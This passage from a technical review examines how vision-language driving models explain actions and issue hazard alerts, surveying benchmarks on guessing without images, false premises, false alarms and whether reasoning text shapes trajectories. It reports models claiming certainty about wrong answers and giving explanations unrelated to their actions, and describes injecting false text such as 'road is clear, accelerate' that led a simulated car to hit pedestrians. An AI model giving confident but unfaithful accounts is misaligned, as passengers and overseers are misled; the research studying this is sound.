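A model can do this well without an image because it can guess the answers from the questions. A typical question asks how the object at pixel position (480, 520) in the front camera is moving, with "going ahead", "turn left" and "turn right" as options. Something near the middle of a front camera's image is probably a car in the same lane, and most such cars are going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 chose "going ahead" every time, whatever the image showed. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues drew their questions, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behaviour. For DriveBench, they rebalanced the answers and removed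 cases that depended on turn signals, earlier frames or partly hidden vehicles, so the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest scenes.

GPT-4o's near-identical results show that the images did not raise its accuracy, though it may still have used them and got different questions right each time. The results also show that a confident description is poor evidence that the model found its answer in the image. In a car, a model that guesses from what is usual will be right on most streets, but it will fail on unusual ones, where passengers are most likely to want an explanation.

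In other tests, how much the image helped depended on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions designed not to hint at their answers, and models got 40 to 69% of the basic ones right with the image and 5 to 9% without it. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed accuracy on some tasks in a benchmark but cut it by up to 60 percentage points on others. Gemma4-31B scored 100% on one multiple-choice task without the images.

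DriveBench also showed that models can detect a degraded image without reporting it. When the question referred to the corruption, for instance by mentioning a snowy day, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by almost 20 points on average, and some models began to answer that they could not determine how the object was moving. When asked what was wrong with the image, GPT-4o identified the type of corruption 40% of the time and the best model, Oryx, 52%. A developer could therefore prompt the model about image quality before requesting an explanation, but a check that fails about half the time would need support from other sensors.

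### Newer models and missing evidence

The models in DriveBench date from 2023 and 2024. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five others, including the recent Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on a benchmark called DriveAnswer. Each model receives every question twice, first with all the views and moments it needs, then with images that lack something essential, such as the earlier frames that would reveal motion. A model passes only if it answers correctly the first time and abstains the second.

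| Model | Right with enough evidence | Answered without enough evidence | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

Results were especially poor on motion questions. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of them correctly when it had enough frames, but passed both parts for only 1%, because it almost never abstained when the frames that could justify its answer were removed. On questions that relate a road user to the map, even Gemma-4-12B answered only 55% correctly with full evidence.

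After the researchers trained the two strongest models on matched pairs of this kind, Gemma-4-12B answered without enough evidence in only 0.4% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.7%, and both passed more than 80% of the pairs. Training can therefore nearly eliminate guessing, at least for the kinds of question in the benchmark. DriveAnswer removes frames and camera views but never degrades an image, so these results don't show that the trained models would also abstain in fog.

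Gangisetty and colleagues edited clear scenes to add fog, rain or snow, and asked six models the same yes-or-no questions again. The models changed their answers 29% of the time on average, from 13% for Moondream 2B to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. Some answers should stay the same in any weather, but 13% seems low for questions about headlights, speed and overtaking.

The 2026 tests of missing evidence and edited weather covered only open models with at most 12 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may do considerably better, but passengers may not benefit if a car has to run a small model to answer quickly.

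### Right about the object, wrong about what to do

Even an accurate description may not lead to a good decision. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark earlier called AutoDriDM, tests description and decision-making separately. Its 6,650 questions cover three levels: objects (which one matters most and what state it is in), scenes (weather, light and special factors such as roadworks), and decisions (the best action and whether a given action is safe). Two experienced drivers labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements.

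The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine open models from the Gemma, Llama, LLaVA, Phi and Qwen families. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, at 64.8%. It recognised weather and light 92.5% of the time, special factors 46.4%, and the best action 57.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised special factors only 25.6% of the time. A model that overlooks roadworks can give the passenger a misleading reason for a lane change even if it describes every car correctly.

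*Drive-P2D* also reports the Pearson correlation r between each model's scores on different tasks. This is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Most values lay between −0.2 and 0.2. At r = 0.2, one set of scores accounts for 4% of the variation in the other. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions pull correlations towards zero, which may partly explain the low values. Still, a model's correct description of a scene is weak evidence that it would choose the right action, and vice versa.

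The benchmark includes 60 pairs of scenes that look alike. A model that got 60% of single scenes right would get both scenes right in 36% of pairs if its successes were independent. Almost all the models did worse than this calculation predicts. That can happen when a model reacts to the general look of a street and gives both scenes the same answer, even though a small detail calls for different answers.

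### Answers that change, and events that have not happened yet

A model that really recognises a pedestrian should give the same answer to a multiple-choice question whatever order the options appear in. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, a workshop paper at the CVPR computer vision conference, using FutureVQA, a benchmark of 2,700 human-written questions with four options each. They shuffled the options between trials and gave credit only if the model was right every time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.2% on a single trial to 66.1%, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's from 79.1% to 69.1%, and CogVLM 17B's from 53.1% to 29.3%.

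Guessing explains most of these drops. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy s on a single trial is then

s = k + (1 − k)/4

For GPT-4o, s = 0.762 gives k = 0.68. Guessing correctly four times in a row is very rare, so GPT-4o should score about 68% on the repeated test, close to the measured 66.1%. By the same calculation, CogVLM should score about 38%, but it scored 29%, which suggests that the order of the options also affected its answers.

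The second part of the study tested predictions, which many explanations contain, such as "A pedestrian is about to cross". The models received five seconds of driving, at one frame per second, and answered questions about what the scene would look like between one and 12 seconds later. GPT-4o got 59.1% right at one second and 31.6% at 12. Some decline is unavoidable because the future is uncertain, but LLaVA-Video, which learned from video as well as images, fell less over the same range, from 53.7% to 43.4%. Being good at reading a picture did not make a model good at predicting how the scene would develop. The other models in the study were GPT-4o mini, several older versions of LLaVA, Qwen-VL, Yi-VL and VideoLLaMA2, and most of them now have successors.

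### Factual errors and misplaced confidence

*AUTOTRUST* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared two general models, GPT-4o mini and LLaVA-1.6, with four trained for driving: DriveLM-Agent, DriveLM-Challenge, Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD. The factual questions asked whether objects were present, what they were, how many there were and what they were doing. On questions with a fixed set of answers, GPT-4o mini averaged 56.1%, LLaVA-1.6 54.1%, Dolphins 51.1% and EM-VLM4AD, the weakest, 32.9%. The driving models were no more accurate than the general ones, perhaps because they were built on older or smaller language models.

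The same models scored far higher on open questions. GPT-4o graded each answer and a reference answer for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and GPT-4o mini's score was 98.2% of the reference's. The two sets of questions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a model that gets many simple facts wrong can evidently still score very well by giving detailed, helpful-sounding answers.

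To measure confidence, Hua and colleagues followed each answer with "Are you sure you accurately answered the question?" LLaVA-1.6 answered wrongly and then replied that it was sure in 45.5% of all cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 28.0%. (*AUTOTRUST* attributes the 45% to GPT-4o mini in its text but to LLaVA in its table.) For DriveLM-Challenge the figure was only 1.2%, because its replies expressed doubt about nearly every answer, which would be little help to a passenger.

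### Questions that contain a mistake

If a passenger asks "Why did we stop for the dog?" when there was no dog, the question has a false premise. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test of such questions, distinguishes two errors a model can make. It may treat something visible as evidence for the missing object, for instance by mistaking a windblown plastic bag for the dog, or it may cite no visual evidence and answer as if the dog existed because the question mentions it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) sorted false premises into 13 subtypes in *Judge Before Answer*. They found that multimodal models still had trouble recognising them, though training on such questions helped considerably.

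*AUTOTRUST* includes a similar test with driving scenes. Before each question, the researchers put a statement that contradicted the image, opening with words such as "It seems". On one set of Japanese driving scenes, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 40.0%, LLaVA-1.6's from 69.8% to 26.8%, and DriveLM-Agent's from 53.0% to 7.3%. Guessing would have scored well above 7.3%, so DriveLM-Agent must often have accepted the false statement. On a set of British scenes, however, LLaVA-1.6 lost only two points.

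Questions about what might have happened can also lead models to invent objects. *UDVideoQA* (2026), a traffic-video benchmark whose tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, includes a question about what might have happened if a van had not yielded. Models often answered with a standard accident story without checking whether the clip contained a pedestrian. Such an answer can sound reasonable and score well even though the danger it describes never existed.

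Atakishiyev and colleagues used follow-up questions to probe a model's first explanation. They showed Video-LLaMA2 four driving scenes and asked why something had happened, why it had happened instead of something else, and what would have happened under other conditions. The model answered correctly in three scenes. In the fourth, its first explanation was wrong, and the model could not justify it when asked a contrasting question. Four hand-picked scenes can't provide an error rate, and the questions were not designed to contain false premises. But the method could expose a bad explanation if the replies are judged by someone who knows what happened, which rules out a passenger who did not see the road.

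Negated questions can also cause errors. When Gangisetty and colleagues tested six models on negated versions of their bad-weather questions, five scored between 37% and 52%, where random guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 73%. A passenger who asks "Is there nobody in our lane?" may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks "Is there anybody in our lane?"

When a question contains a mistake, a plain "no" is less useful than a correction. *The Promise of Premise* (2017) proposed that a system identify the part of the question that does not fit the image, because this can correct the person's misunderstanding. For the passenger who asked about the dog, a good answer would be "I didn't detect a dog. A pedestrian was crossing when the car braked." A model would need the logged detections to give that answer reliably.

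## Wrong hazard alerts

A hazard alert warns of a danger on the road, whether or not the car has acted on it, such as "Pedestrian stepping out on the right, prepare to brake." An explanation accompanies something the car does, whereas an alert system has to check for danger throughout the drive, nearly all of which is safe.

### Four steps from video to warning

The system has to find the object that creates the risk, judge how serious the risk is, write the warning, and decide whether to issue it. *DriveSafe* (2026) describes most of this process as a function of a video v:

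(r, C, b, s) = F(v)

Here r is a yes-or-no verdict on risk, C is a sentence describing the risk, b is a box around the risky object in the image, and s is a safety suggestion. The system first writes a description of the whole scene, and a language model derives the other outputs from it. If the description leaves out a pedestrian, the warning probably will too.

When the woman steps off the right-hand kerb at the crossing, each step can fail. The system may not detect her, or may mistake a litter bin for a pedestrian. It may detect her but judge a parked van to be the greater danger. It may judge the risk correctly and then write "pedestrian on the left". Its warning threshold may be so low that it reacts to everyone on the pavement, or so high that it stays silent. It may also issue the warning too late.

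These failures lead to three kinds of error. A false alert warns of a danger that does not exist. A missed hazard is a danger that the system does not warn about. An alert can also identify the right danger but give the wrong location or advice, as in "Pedestrian crossing from the left, keep right", which would steer the car towards the pedestrian. A test that checks only whether the system warned of a pedestrian would count this alert as a success.

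*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which half of the visual markers on road videos pointed to the wrong place. Correct markers helped people locate hazards faster, but wrong ones greatly reduced their accuracy.

### The DRAMA clips

Much of the training data for risk descriptions comes from a dataset that Malla, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DRAMA*. They recorded 91 hours of driving in Tokyo and kept 17,785 two-second clips in which the driver braked in response to something outside the car. Annotators marked whether each clip contained a risk. If it did, they identified the most important object, described its appearance, motion and position, and explained why it was risky. The object was a vehicle in 71.9% of cases, a pedestrian or cyclist in 19.6%, and infrastructure such as a traffic light in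 8.5%.

Malla and colleagues trained a network to write the risk description and then draw a box around the object. They scored the boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The average was 73.7% for vehicles, 28.6% for pedestrians and 27.1% for cyclists. Writing the description first produced better boxes than drawing the box first. However, the box is not an independent check on the description, because the network derives it from that description.

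### UniDrive: describing and locating the risk

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniDrive*, added to the DRAMA annotations by hand. Each clip now has a description of the main risk and its cause, the car's apparent intention, and a piece of driving advice. Their model has two branches because video reveals motion, while small objects need a sharp image. One branch processes five frames, each reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, and the other processes the latest frame at higher resolution. The model combines them as follows:

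F = αA + (1 − α)Q

Q represents the video, A represents the details the model retrieves from the sharp image using Q as a guide, and α is a learned weight between 0 and 1. Llama 2 7B, a language model, uses the result to write the description and then the coordinates of the box.

The table compares UniDrive with reduced versions of itself and with two general models. CIDEr is a word-overlap score, and the other columns give the average IoU in per cent.

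| Model | CIDEr | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDrive | 277.5 | 61.2 | 31.0 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
| Without the video branch | 246.7 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 64.3 | 82.1 |
| Without the high-resolution branch | 238.2 | 47.9 | 12.4 | 60.7 | 78.5 |
| Both branches, simply joined together | 222.8 | 44.6 | 9.7 | 58.1 | 70.2 |
| Video-LLaMA | 229.5 | 42.8 | 6.9 | 55.3 | 67.9 |
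| Shikra | 204.7 | 50.3 | 10.4 | 59.5 | 73.8 |

The high-resolution branch accounts for most of the improvement on small objects, but 31% is still low. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of 31% when one is shifted sideways by about half its width, though an average of 31% may also combine good boxes with complete misses. Malla and colleagues' older network, which had no large language model, reached 61.4% over all objects. That figure comes from different clips, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think that UniDrive locates risks better overall. *DRAMA-X* (Godbole, Gao and Tu, 2025) also found that precise localisation was a critical bottleneck for VLMs.

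Gao and colleagues also describe two failures in which UniDrive flagged a real object that was not the main danger. In one, it warned about a pedestrian on the pavement, but the annotators had marked a stopped car that narrowed the road. In the other, a pedestrian was walking in the car's lane and the correct advice was to brake and yield, but UniDrive flagged a large parked vehicle and advised the driver to move slightly and pass. Everything it mentioned was there, so a check for invented objects would not have caught this mistake.

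### Why a preferred explanation may still be wrong

Gao and colleagues showed 25 licensed drivers, aged 20 to 32, explanations from UniDrive and Video-LLaMA side by side for 30 difficult scenes. The drivers preferred UniDrive's explanations for usefulness in 74.7% of comparisons, for accuracy in 76.8% and for trustworthiness in 82.0%.

The accuracy figure is based on which explanation participants thought described the scene more precisely. Gao and colleagues did not check these choices against the annotations. If both explanations omitted the pedestrian in the lane, a participant could still prefer one of them, and a participant who had also missed her would not notice the omission. The participants saw the scenes, so their preferences are some evidence of accuracy, but a 76.8% preference does not mean that 76.8% of the explanations were correct.

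Participants trusted UniDrive more in 82.0% of comparisons and judged it more accurate in 76.8%, so in at least 5.2% of comparisons they trusted it more without judging it more accurate. Gao and colleagues argue that the preference reflects more than fluent wording, but the study did not vary fluency and correctness separately. A better test would include polished explanations that name the wrong hazard and clumsy ones that name the right hazard.

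### Right risk level, wrong reason

*VISION-RISK* (Constantin, Toma and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that rates a clip as low, medium or high risk and writes a reason. On test clips, all of its high-risk ratings were correct, and it identified 98.6% of the high-risk clips. Only 49.9% of its medium-risk ratings were correct, and it identified 45.2% of the medium-risk clips.

The high-risk result probably overstates how well the model recognises danger. The high-risk clips came from a dataset of crashes, while the low- and medium-risk clips came from ordinary driving around San Francisco, so the model could have learned to tell the two datasets apart by their cameras or picture quality. It did recognise the high-risk scenes in a further set of internet videos, but it had trouble with low and medium risk in unfamiliar places.

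The model sometimes gave a wrong reason for a correct rating. In some crash videos, it called an overtaking manoeuvre a U-turn or failed to identify the vehicle that had caused the accident. Without optimisation, it also took about six seconds to process each clip on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer, which is long enough for a car at 36 km/h to travel 60 metres.

Constantin and colleagues ran Dolphins, the older driving model, on the same test clips for comparison. Only 16.8% of its "high" risk ratings were correct. One recurring error was to correctly describe a car turning right at an intersection but rate the scene high risk even though the intersection was empty.

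### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts if hazards are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 short intervals contains a hazard, and the system catches 95% of hazards and raises a false alert in 1% of safe intervals. Over 100,000 intervals, it issues 95 correct alerts for the 100 intervals with a hazard and 999 false alerts for the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, are correct.

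In general, if p is the share of intervals with a hazard, d the share of hazards caught and f the false-alert rate, then

share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With p and d unchanged, the false-alert rate has a large effect:

| False alerts in safe intervals | False alerts per 100,000 intervals | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 49% |
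| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% |

At a false-alert rate of 1%, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are real, which stays at about 9%. Requiring stronger evidence before the system issues an alert raises that share, but the system then usually misses more hazards.

If each interval lasts two seconds, a 1% rate means about one false alert every three minutes, or 60 per 100 miles at 30 miles per hour. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a road test in which a conventional collision-warning system produced 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles.

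DRAMA can't show whether a language-based system comes close to that figure. Malla and colleagues selected clips in which the driver braked, so annotators marked 95.95% of them as risky, and a model that always answered "risky" would score about as well. Only 719 clips are left to test for false alerts. Even if a system raised no alerts on them, the 95% upper limit on its false-alert rate would be about 3/719, or 0.4%. In the example above, a rate of 0.4% would make about four in five alerts false. These clips are also hardly typical of safe driving, because the driver braked in them too. Measuring the rate properly would take many hours of uneventful driving.

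### Whether drivers keep responding

One false alert can make drivers slower to respond to the next real one. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 drivers in a simulator received spoken or written messages asking them to make way for an emergency vehicle. Drivers whose first alert was real delayed the vehicle by 1.58 seconds on average, compared with 8.45 seconds at the first real alert for drivers who had already had a false one. The latter group's average delay fell to 3.95 seconds at the next real alert, so the effect was at least partly reversible.

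Song and Wolfe tested beeps that warned of hazards in dashcam videos. In their first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and the beeps helped people respond faster even when the beeps came slightly late or were missing from a fifth of the videos. In the second, half of the videos were safe and some beeps were false. The beeps no longer helped people detect hazards, even in a group for whom 80 of 100 beeps were real. False alarms may not be the whole reason, since hazards were also less common and people detected most of them without help.

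The effect of a false alarm also depends on whether drivers can understand why it sounded. Lees and Lee tested 64 drivers in a simulator, some of whom received 17 alarms, only five of which signalled a real danger. The 12 unneeded alarms accompanied visible events, such as a vehicle parking, for one group and came at random for another. Random alarms reduced drivers' trust and willingness to respond, whereas alarms with an understandable cause increased both. This could favour language-based alerts, because a phrase such as "pedestrian near the kerb" identifies what set off the warning. But if there is no pedestrian, the phrase may make the error more obvious than a beep would.

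Large, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*, also found that fewer false alarms did not always mean more trust. Their 24 drivers received warnings about pedestrians approaching the road, some of whom then stopped at the kerb. The share of false warnings rose from 20% when they came two seconds before a possible collision to 80% when they came five seconds before. Trust was highest at three and four seconds, when 40% and 60% were false. The two-second warnings probably earned less trust because they came late, and even the false warnings referred to a pedestrian the driver could see.

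People may therefore tolerate many unneeded alerts if they can see the cause and still have time to act. However, none of these experiments tested a case where only 9% of alerts were real.

### What a wrong alert costs a passenger and a supervising driver

A false alert can make a supervising driver brake or swerve. In a simulator study, *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (2024), more than two thirds of drivers released the accelerator after a false warning, but only 6.2% braked. At that rate, the 999 false alerts in the example would cause drivers to brake needlessly about 62 times in 56 hours of driving, or roughly once an hour. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) notes that sudden braking after a warning can force following drivers to brake hard too.

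Bad advice may be worse than a needless warning, because a driver who follows advice to move over for a parked vehicle could steer towards a pedestrian. A missed hazard is dangerous if the driver has come to assume that no warning means the road is clear. Lees and Lee call this dependence "reliance" and distinguish it from "compliance", the willingness to respond to a warning.

Still, a supervising driver may be better off with a system whose alerts are mostly false. Let B be the benefit of an alert when the danger is real, C the cost of a false alert, and q the probability that an alert is real. The alert is worth issuing if qB > (1 − q)C, or

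q > C / (B + C)

If B is 20 times C, the threshold is about 5%, so alerts that are real 9% of the time are worthwhile. But suppose false alerts have led the driver to respond to only a quarter of real ones, while each false alert distracts her as much as before. B then falls to five times C, the threshold rises to 17%, and the same alerts do more harm than good.

A correct hazard alert is usually much less useful to a passenger than to a driver, because the passenger can't brake for a pedestrian and the car may already be braking. A false alert can still frighten her or make her doubt the car. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), which used simulated drives, trust fell within ten seconds of 25.2% of false alarms and rose after 18.5%. Missed alarms damaged trust more than false ones did, so a passenger who sees a danger but gets no alert may worry that the car has not detected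 it.

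## Whether the stated reason is why the vehicle acted

Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reason is what caused the action. Consistency is weaker, requiring only that the manoeuvre described in the text match the vehicle's trajectory. For example, "yielding to a pedestrian" is consistent with braking even if something else made the car brake.

Researchers can test faithfulness by replacing a VLA's text while keeping the camera images and all other inputs the same. At the crossing, they might replace "yield to the pedestrian" with "keep speed, the road is clear". If the planned braking stays the same, the text was not needed to produce it. In their survey, Tang and colleagues also recommend checking that changes to irrelevant words do not affect the trajectory.

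Researchers can also erase the woman from the images and run the whole model again. If the new text still mentions her, the text does not depend on seeing her. If the text no longer mentions her but the car slows exactly as before, the car would have slowed without her.

Neither test settles the matter alone. A text edit can't show that the stated cause is real, because a model could also follow text that describes a hallucinated dog. Erasing the woman from the images may change the trajectory even if the text has no influence on it. An explanation can also be true without influencing the driving. If the planning network brakes for the woman and the text happens to mention her, the stated reason is correct, but nothing in the model ensures that the text will be correct next time.

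### Subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase

A network may react to any change in its input, including new wording with the same meaning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, correct for this. They record the trajectory a₀ that a model plans from its own text, the trajectory aₜ that it plans from an edited text, and the trajectory aₚ that it plans from a paraphrase. For each scene they calculate

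Δ = D(aₜ, a₀) − D(aₚ, a₀)

D is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories. If an edit moves the path by 1.0 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4 m, Δ is 0.6 m. ADE usually measures how far a planned path is from a human driver's. Here both paths come from the same model, so a large value means the path moved far, but not necessarily that it got worse.

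In one test, a language model changed Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision, for example from nudging left around a truck on the right to nudging right around a truck on the left. On average, this moved the trajectory 0.639 m further than a paraphrase did. That is about 19% of the 3.28 m that the trajectory moved when the camera images were blanked.

These figures don't show that the text determines 19% of the driving, because blank images are an unnatural input and the 3.28 m partly reflects how the model responds to them. The average of 0.639 m also mixes decisions that call for very different movements. If a car at 36 km/h brakes at 3 m/s² instead of keeping its speed, the two paths have an ADE of about 18 m over Alpamayo's 6.4 seconds. Switching a half-metre nudge from left to right gives an ADE of at most 1 m. So 0.639 m would be a strong response to a reversed nudge but a very weak one to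 a reversed decision to stop. Δ also doesn't measure direction, so a path that moves left after the text changes to "right" counts as much as one that moves right.

### Four models and five edits

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of street scenes with questions and answers, and 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They ran each test with three random seeds. Some edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with an equal length of meaningless filler. Others changed only the decision, by rewriting it freely, negating it with a fixed template, or substituting a decision from another scene. The table shows the average movement in metres beyond the paraphrase effect and, for scale, the effect of blanking the cameras.

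| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
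| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depended on having some reasoning text, but depended little on what the text meant. On DriveLM, deleting the reasoning moved the path by 0.450 m, while substituting a decision from another scene moved it by about a centimetre. The same pattern appeared on PhysicalAI-AV. Rewriting the decision affected ORION no more than paraphrasing it did. Rewriting affected Alpamayo R1 much more than negation did, which is odd if the model uses the decision's meaning, because both edits change that meaning.

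Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of decision, but deleting its text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. This suggests that its usual text adds little to what the planning network already gets from the images and the car's motion, although contradictory text can still change the path.

Testing whether edits to the reasoning text change the path is unnecessary when a model's planning component does not receive that text. Manalu and colleagues left out another model, OmniDrive, for this reason.

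### Erasing the object that the text mentions

For the scene edits, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in each model's stated reason from every camera view. Five people rated three image-editing tools. ObjectClear scored highest, averaging 4.61 out of 5, mainly because it also removed shadows and reflections. A leftover shadow could let the model detect that something was there. The final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

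When the models ran again, none of the new texts treated the erased object as present, which shows that the mentions depended on the images and were not just stock phrases. But the trajectory did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, while the path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the outputs and do not report how common they were.

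A good test also erases objects that should not affect the decision. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, masked objects in accident videos. People changed their decisions only when the masked object was a cause of the accident. The VLMs changed theirs at similar rates whether or not the object was a cause. If erasing the woman changes a model's decision, that is therefore weak evidence that she was the reason, unless erasing an irrelevant object, such as a litter bin, does not change it.

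Oh and Lee also trained small models to first consider how the accident would have been avoided without its cause, and then choose an action. This extra reasoning made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on clips where the right choice was to stop, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on clips where it was to keep speed. The models' visual attention hardly changed. So writing about causes can change what a model does without making it better at identifying the cause.

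### Whether the car goes the way the text states

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's trajectory ended on the side given in its own unedited text, using only scenes in which the text committed to left or right. On the PhysicalAI-AV dataset, the two matched in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5, 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo R1 and 66 of 74 (89%) for AutoVLA. On a different dataset, AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes (93%).

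The gap is large, but the endpoint is a poor measure for small movements. A car that nudges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane 6.4 seconds later, so its endpoint no longer shows the nudge. Bends cause a bigger problem if, as seems likely, "left" and "right" are relative to the car's initial heading. On a curve of radius r, a car that travels a distance d ends up to the side by about

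y = d² / 2r

At 36 km/h the car covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds. On a bend with a radius of one kilometre, which looks almost straight, its sideways displacement y is about 2 m. If the bend is to the right, a car that correctly moves half a metre to the left would still end 1.5 m to the right of its original heading, and the test would count a contradiction.

AutoVLA probably had easier cases. On DriveLM, the median endpoints of its "left" and "right" trajectories were 7.06 m apart, which suggests turns at junctions more than small sideways adjustments. For Alpamayo 1.5, the medians were 0.01 m apart. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the text and the turn.

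A result of 46% is close to the 50% expected by chance. Text unrelated to the path would produce it, but so would accurate text about small nudges if road curvature determined where the paths ended. The editing test gives some reason to suspect the measure, because rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.09 m more than paraphrasing it did. It would be fairer to measure the car's distance from the lane centre as it passes the truck, or to compare its path with the one it plans when the text gives the opposite direction.

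### Agreement without influence, and influence without agreement

Nguyen and colleagues compared speed instead of direction, checking whether the text and the planned motion agreed on speeding up, keeping speed or slowing down. Their VLADriveBench tests also supplied the hallucination rates for ORION and Alpamayo. ORION's text and motion agreed 74 to 100% of the time across all scene types and distances. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement was high far from an obstacle but fell to 47% within ten metres of a crossing pedestrian.

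Much of that drop came from timing. Alpamayo 1.5 slowed early and was already crawling when it got close, but it kept producing text that called for slowing down. A passenger would hear about a manoeuvre that was nearly over, which is misleading in a different way from hearing the wrong reason.

Replacing the text reversed the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues first put each model's own text through the replacement procedure, and the path changed by no more than two millimetres. Any larger change therefore came from the new words. They then gave ORION a text about a pedestrian blocking the lane and the need to stop, although the simulated street was empty. The car planned to go 0.19 m further over the next three seconds. When it drove with this text throughout, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s.

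ORION slowed in response to one text it had written, shortening its path by 0.43 m, even though the advice in that text was to maintain speed. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the path by almost as much, 0.42 m, and the word "depicts" repeated to the same length shortened it by 0.82 m. ORION's planning network evidently reacted to something in the text other than its meaning. Its text and action agree because both depend on the same images.

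Alpamayo 1.5's planned path changed in the direction the text implied. On the empty street, text about a pedestrian in the lane shortened the path by 0.35 m over two seconds, text about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 m, and text about a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 m. These small changes added up when the car drove on the altered plans. After 5.9 seconds, the text about a stationary car had left it 20.1 m behind where it would normally have been.

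If text influences the path, a hallucination in the text can cause a driving error. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on a simulated road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 the text "road is clear, accelerate". With its own text, it had stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car that filled the lane. The effects are probably smaller on real streets, because Alpamayo gets less visual information from simulated images than from real ones.

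Both research groups found that changing the meaning of the text had little coherent effect on ORION, a clear effect on Alpamayo 1.5, and a weaker or less regular effect on Alpamayo R1. Manalu and colleagues say the two Alpamayo models differ only in their final training, where version 1.5 had reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues report that version 1.5 also has a stronger language backbone and more training data, so the comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning made the difference.

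Nguyen and colleagues judged Alpamayo 1.5 "strongly causal" and Manalu and colleagues judged it weakly coupled, mostly because they used different measures. Nguyen and colleagues divided the average shift by its spread and got about 1, conventionally a large effect. Manalu and colleagues divided the average shift by the effect of blanking the cameras and got 19%. A shift of a few tens of centimetres can be very consistent and still be small compared with the effect of the images. The settings also differ, since an empty simulated street offers little visual evidence against a false text, while a recorded real street may offer plenty.

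The apparent match between the two findings of poor agreement is even weaker. One finding concerns speed and comes largely from late text. The other concerns direction and may come partly from the endpoint measure, so neither confirms the other. High agreement with little use of meaning does recur, in ORION for speed and in AutoVLA for direction. Checking whether words and motion match is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention.

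### Whether reasoning is a by-product

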